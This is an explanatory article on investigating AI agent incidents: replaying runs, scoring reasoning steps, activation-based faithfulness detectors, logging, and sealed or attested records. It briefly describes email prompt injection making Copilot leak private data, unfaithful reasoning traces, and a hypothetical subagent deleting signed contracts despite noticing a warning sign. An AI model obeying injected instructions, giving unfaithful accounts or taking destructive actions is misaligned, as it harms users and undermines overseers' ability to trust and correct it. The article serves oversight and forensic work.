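The inputs are more useful than the actions for finding an influence that the trace leaves out. If a trace never mentions a professor's hint, the reader has no reason to suspect one, but the full prompt contains it. The record has to include the text that reached the model, which may differ from the text that was available. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the surrounding software did not pass on all the error messages. Its trace might look careless even though the model never saw the message it needed.

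Inputs and traces can also help explain different parts of the same failure. In 2025 researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private information. The email shows where the instructions came from. But Ezell and colleagues point out that the public accounts do not establish whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's, or recognised that they were not and followed them anyway. A trace might show which happened, and the two failures could need different fixes.

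Most of a model's input makes no difference to what it does, so finding a suspicious sentence in the prompt shows only that the sentence could have influenced the model's behavior.

### Replaying the run

An investigator can test whether a suspicious sentence influenced an agent's action by running the model again from a saved state, with and without the sentence. If the agent deletes a file in 40 of 50 replays with the sentence and in 3 of 50 without it, the sentence clearly matters, even if the original trace never mentions it.

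An investigator can test a step of the reasoning in much the same way. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small Qwen3 models from every step of their traces, 50 times each, and counted how often they reached the original answer:

advantage of a step = share reaching the original answer after the step − share reaching it before the step

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it should check the problem setup again for a possible error. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. Although the two sentences look equally important, the first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to find a wrong sign.

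The team called a step consequential if it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points, and only about 2% of steps did. They then asked other language models to pick out these steps by reading the trace. The best model without special training got one-ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. So an investigator who picks out the sentences that sound decisive may well pick the wrong ones, though the study did not test human readers.

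Training helped the judges mainly with wrong answers. Of the steps that the better trained judges ranked in their top 0.5%, 55% to 60% were consequential when the final answer was wrong, compared with only 8% to 16% when it was right. This is mildly encouraging, since investigators mostly deal with failures. However, Du and colleagues suspect that part of the difference arises because wrong answers often appear suddenly in the last step, where they are easy to spot.

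A step with no advantage may still be necessary. If a model can reliably work out a logical expression, it will reach the right answer from any point in its trace, so no single step changes its chances, even though it may have to write out every part of the calculation. The measure is most useful for choices that could have gone either way.

It can also show that the outcome was settled before the model wrote its reasoning. The team gave a model 100 stories in which most people thought the author had behaved badly, and added a cue suggesting that the author had not. Without the cue, 58% of the traces contained at least one step that measurably affected the verdict. With it, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time.

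### What a replay needs

At minimum, the investigator needs the same model, which an outsider often cannot get. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) warn in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that a provider may update or retire a model without notice between the incident and the investigation. METR had this problem in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had already deactivated the main model. The investigator also needs the full prompt, the settings, the surrounding software and whatever the agent's tools and searches returned at the time.

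Random sampling causes a different difficulty. According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026), an output can be reproduced exactly only if the state of the random number generator was saved when the model began to write. A saved seed is enough only if the software resets the generator in a known way. The calculations must also run in the same order, because computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. If two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the text may then change too.

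An investigator interested in intent seldom needs an exact copy, because many replays with different random choices show what the model tends to do, which is the better guide to its goal. These estimates are imprecise, however. With 50 replays, a true rate of 52% will usually be measured as anywhere between about 38% and 66%, so a jump to 94% is convincing, but a 10-point change between two steps could easily be chance. Du and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing neighbouring steps together. Testing every step of a 300-step trace with 50 replays each takes 15,000 replays, and the result still shows only a tendency, so it cannot prove that a sentence was decisive on the one occasion that caused the harm.

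Replaying an agent is harder than replaying an answer to a question, because the agent acts on the world. Repeating a deletion on a live system could destroy more files, and the system will have changed since the first run. Vispute and Kadam suggest feeding the agent the tool results from the original run. This works until the agent does something new, such as opening a file it did not open before, because there is no recorded result to give it. Whoever is running the replay then has to stop or build a copy of the original system.

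In the standard "mocked" replay of the NovaFabric recorder, described by Seyedkazemi Ardebili, any departure from the record ends the run with an error. The replay takes the model's original responses from the record, so it tests the software around the model but provides no new evidence about the model's choices. An investigator should therefore check what a "replayable" log replays before relying on it.

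### Reading the model's internal states

Replay uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Someone with the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the trace. The activations from the original run are usually gone, but the same model can recalculate them from the saved text in a single pass. This needs no random sampling, so it avoids one of the main problems with replay.

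In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a detector called VERITAS on this principle. It uses a technique that translates a model's internal state into the words it makes the model more likely to write later. The team took pairs of traces that answered the same question, one faithful and one unfaithful. They divided each trace into five equal parts, compared the average internal states layer by layer, and looked for the words that best described the difference.

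On one set of questions, words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" were more active inside the model for faithful traces. For a new trace, VERITAS measures how strongly the model's internal states match words of this kind, where in the model they match, and how the match changes as the trace goes on. A simple statistical classifier then uses these measurements to label the trace as faithful or unfaithful.

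The team tested it on five sets of traces and reported balanced accuracy. This is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful traces, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Average using Qwen3 | Average using Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | 75% | 74% |
| Best other method tested | 66% | 64% |
| Small language model reading only the text | 58% | 50% |

VERITAS scored only 64% and 62% on biomedical questions, the hardest set. Even a detector that was 75% accurate on both faithful and unfaithful traces would wrongly flag one faithful trace in four. That may be good enough to choose which traces to read closely, but it is much too weak to settle a dispute about a single trace.

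There is also some doubt about what VERITAS detects. The team ran every trace through one of two small models, with four and eight billion parameters, but other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written many of the traces. The activations therefore often came from a model reading the trace rather than the model that wrote it. They may reflect how another model processes an unfaithful trace. An influence that left no mark on the text would be hard to detect this way.

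The labels are a related problem. In the set with the highest scores, a trace was labeled faithful if it acknowledged relying on a hint, which a careful reader with the full prompt could check directly. In the other sets, human experts decided which traces were faithful, and they could not see inside the models either. Wang and colleagues call the method a diagnostic tool rather than a source of ground truth, which seems right. A stronger test would use activations from the model that wrote the trace and labels from replays.

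### What to keep for an investigation

All these checks depend on records that someone must save before anyone knows there will be an incident. Ezell and colleagues want developers, and the businesses that deploy agents, to keep complete inputs and outputs for every model and other component, including the reasoning traces. They also want them to keep the exact version of the system, its random seeds and temperature (which controls how random its word choices are), and a log of changes to its training and software. For each tool, they want a record of what the agent tried to do, how it gained access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after. In an online shop, for example, that state would include the contents of the basket.

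Much of this information is private, so Ezell and colleagues would limit an incident report to the system version, the settings, a basic description of the tools and a redacted log. The company would keep the rest until an investigator asked for it. They suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, which would be extended after an incident, or from the start for risky work such as making purchases. There is a large exception, because some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible.

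The party that first notices the harm may not have access to the best evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can test whether a corrupted entry in its own database explains the behaviour, but only the model's provider can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples. A regulator who sees only the assistant's replies can show that the behaviour is systematic, but not where it came from.

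Three 2026 proposals would each make part of this material easier to use:

| Proposal | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Structured reasoning record (Vispute and Kadam) | At each step, the agent's stated intent, what it observed and what it inferred, plus each change of plan and who authorised the agent | The agent writes its own reasons; records that join several agents are future work |
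| Sealed run recorder (Seyedkazemi Ardebili) | One signed bundle per run, with links between the records of parent and child agents | Whether the reasoning in the bundle is faithful |
| Hardware attestation (Sokolov) | A signed statement from a security chip about the software and model that were running | Whether the action was authorised or the reasoning faithful |

The structured record is the easiest to search. An engineer could use it to measure how often an agent changes its plan after the first step, across thousands of runs. But the agent writes this record to explain itself, so it should supplement the raw trace, not replace it.

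### Genuine records with false contents

A sealed record can be genuine and still be wrong. NovaFabric seals a record with a signature that shows which key signed it, a timestamp, and an entry in a log that only allows additions. If someone later edits a file, a check of the seal fails. Seyedkazemi Ardebili distinguishes a record that is intact from one that deserves trust, because anybody can create a key or set up a timestamp service. If the signer is unknown, an intact record shows only that nobody has changed it since the signer sealed it.

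Sokolov compares a signed record of an agent's actions to a logbook that the crew write themselves. The software will sign the record even if the operator has secretly swapped the model. He proposes using a security chip that takes a digital fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs that fingerprint. The same signature covers the agent's recorded outcome and a fresh random number from the person checking, so nobody can reuse an old signature.

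In Sokolov's trial, the check accepted a genuine record, flagged a changed model fingerprint, and rejected both an old signature and a forged outcome. The trial used only a software imitation of the chip and a made-up model fingerprint. The approach also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. If it works on real hardware, it would solve one of the replay problems, because an investigator could confirm which version of the model produced the output.

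A seal can show that nobody has altered a record since the signer sealed it, but not that the record is true. If an agent falsifies a tool call and the recorder seals the agent's account of it, the seal only protects a false account from alteration. A recorder can avoid that problem for actions by copying the traffic between the agent and its tools. No equivalent traffic exists for reasons, so a seal on a reasoning trace can't show that the words give the model's real reasons. Similarly, people disagreed about what "I rely on God" meant on the EgyptAir tape without having to doubt the tape itself.

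### From deleted files back to a person

The checks are most useful together, particularly when an instruction has passed through several agents. Suppose a manager asks a coordinating agent to clear out the drafts from the spring project but keep the signed contracts. The coordinator passes the job to a subagent, which deletes 140 files, including six signed contracts. An investigator works backwards from the deletion:

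| Record | What it contains | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent's action log | Deletion of every file in the Drafts folder | Which agent deleted the contracts, and when |
| Subagent's trace | A remark that some file names include "signed", but that the instruction covers all files | It saw a warning sign and followed the instruction anyway |
| Coordinator's message to the subagent | "Delete all files in the spring project's Drafts folder" | The exception for contracts had already gone |
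| Manager's message to the coordinator | Clear out the drafts, keep the signed contracts | The exception was in the original request |
| Coordinator's trace | An assumption that signed contracts are in the Final folder | A possible reason for dropping the exception |
| Coordinator's standing instructions and their change log | A ten-word limit on messages to subagents, which an engineer added the week before | Another possible reason, absent from the trace |

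The manager's request included the exception and the coordinator's did not, so the two messages are enough to show that the coordinator dropped it. The investigator would look for the error in the subagent's work if the coordinator had passed on the exception, and in the manager's request if it had never mentioned the contracts.

The coordinator's reason for dropping the exception is less obvious. Its trace implies that whoever put the contracts in the wrong folder was at fault. But the message to the subagent is nine words long, and adding "except the signed contracts" would have taken it over the word limit. When the investigator replays the coordinator 50 times from the moment before it wrote the message, the coordinator drops the exception 41 times. Without the limit, it drops the exception only 6 times, although it still often assumes that the contracts are in the Final folder.

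The assumption was therefore rarely enough on its own to make the coordinator leave the contracts out. The word limit accounts for at least 35 of the 41 omissions, or about 85%, so the instruction most probably changed because the engineer added the limit. The engineer did not want to delete any contracts and may only have wanted to save money on long messages. Without the replay, an investigator who trusted the trace would have told the staff to file their contracts more carefully and left the limit in place.

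The word limit does not explain why the loss was permanent. To find out, the investigator needs the record of how the subagent gained access to the drive, and might learn from it that an administrator had allowed the subagent to delete files without a backup or a person's approval.
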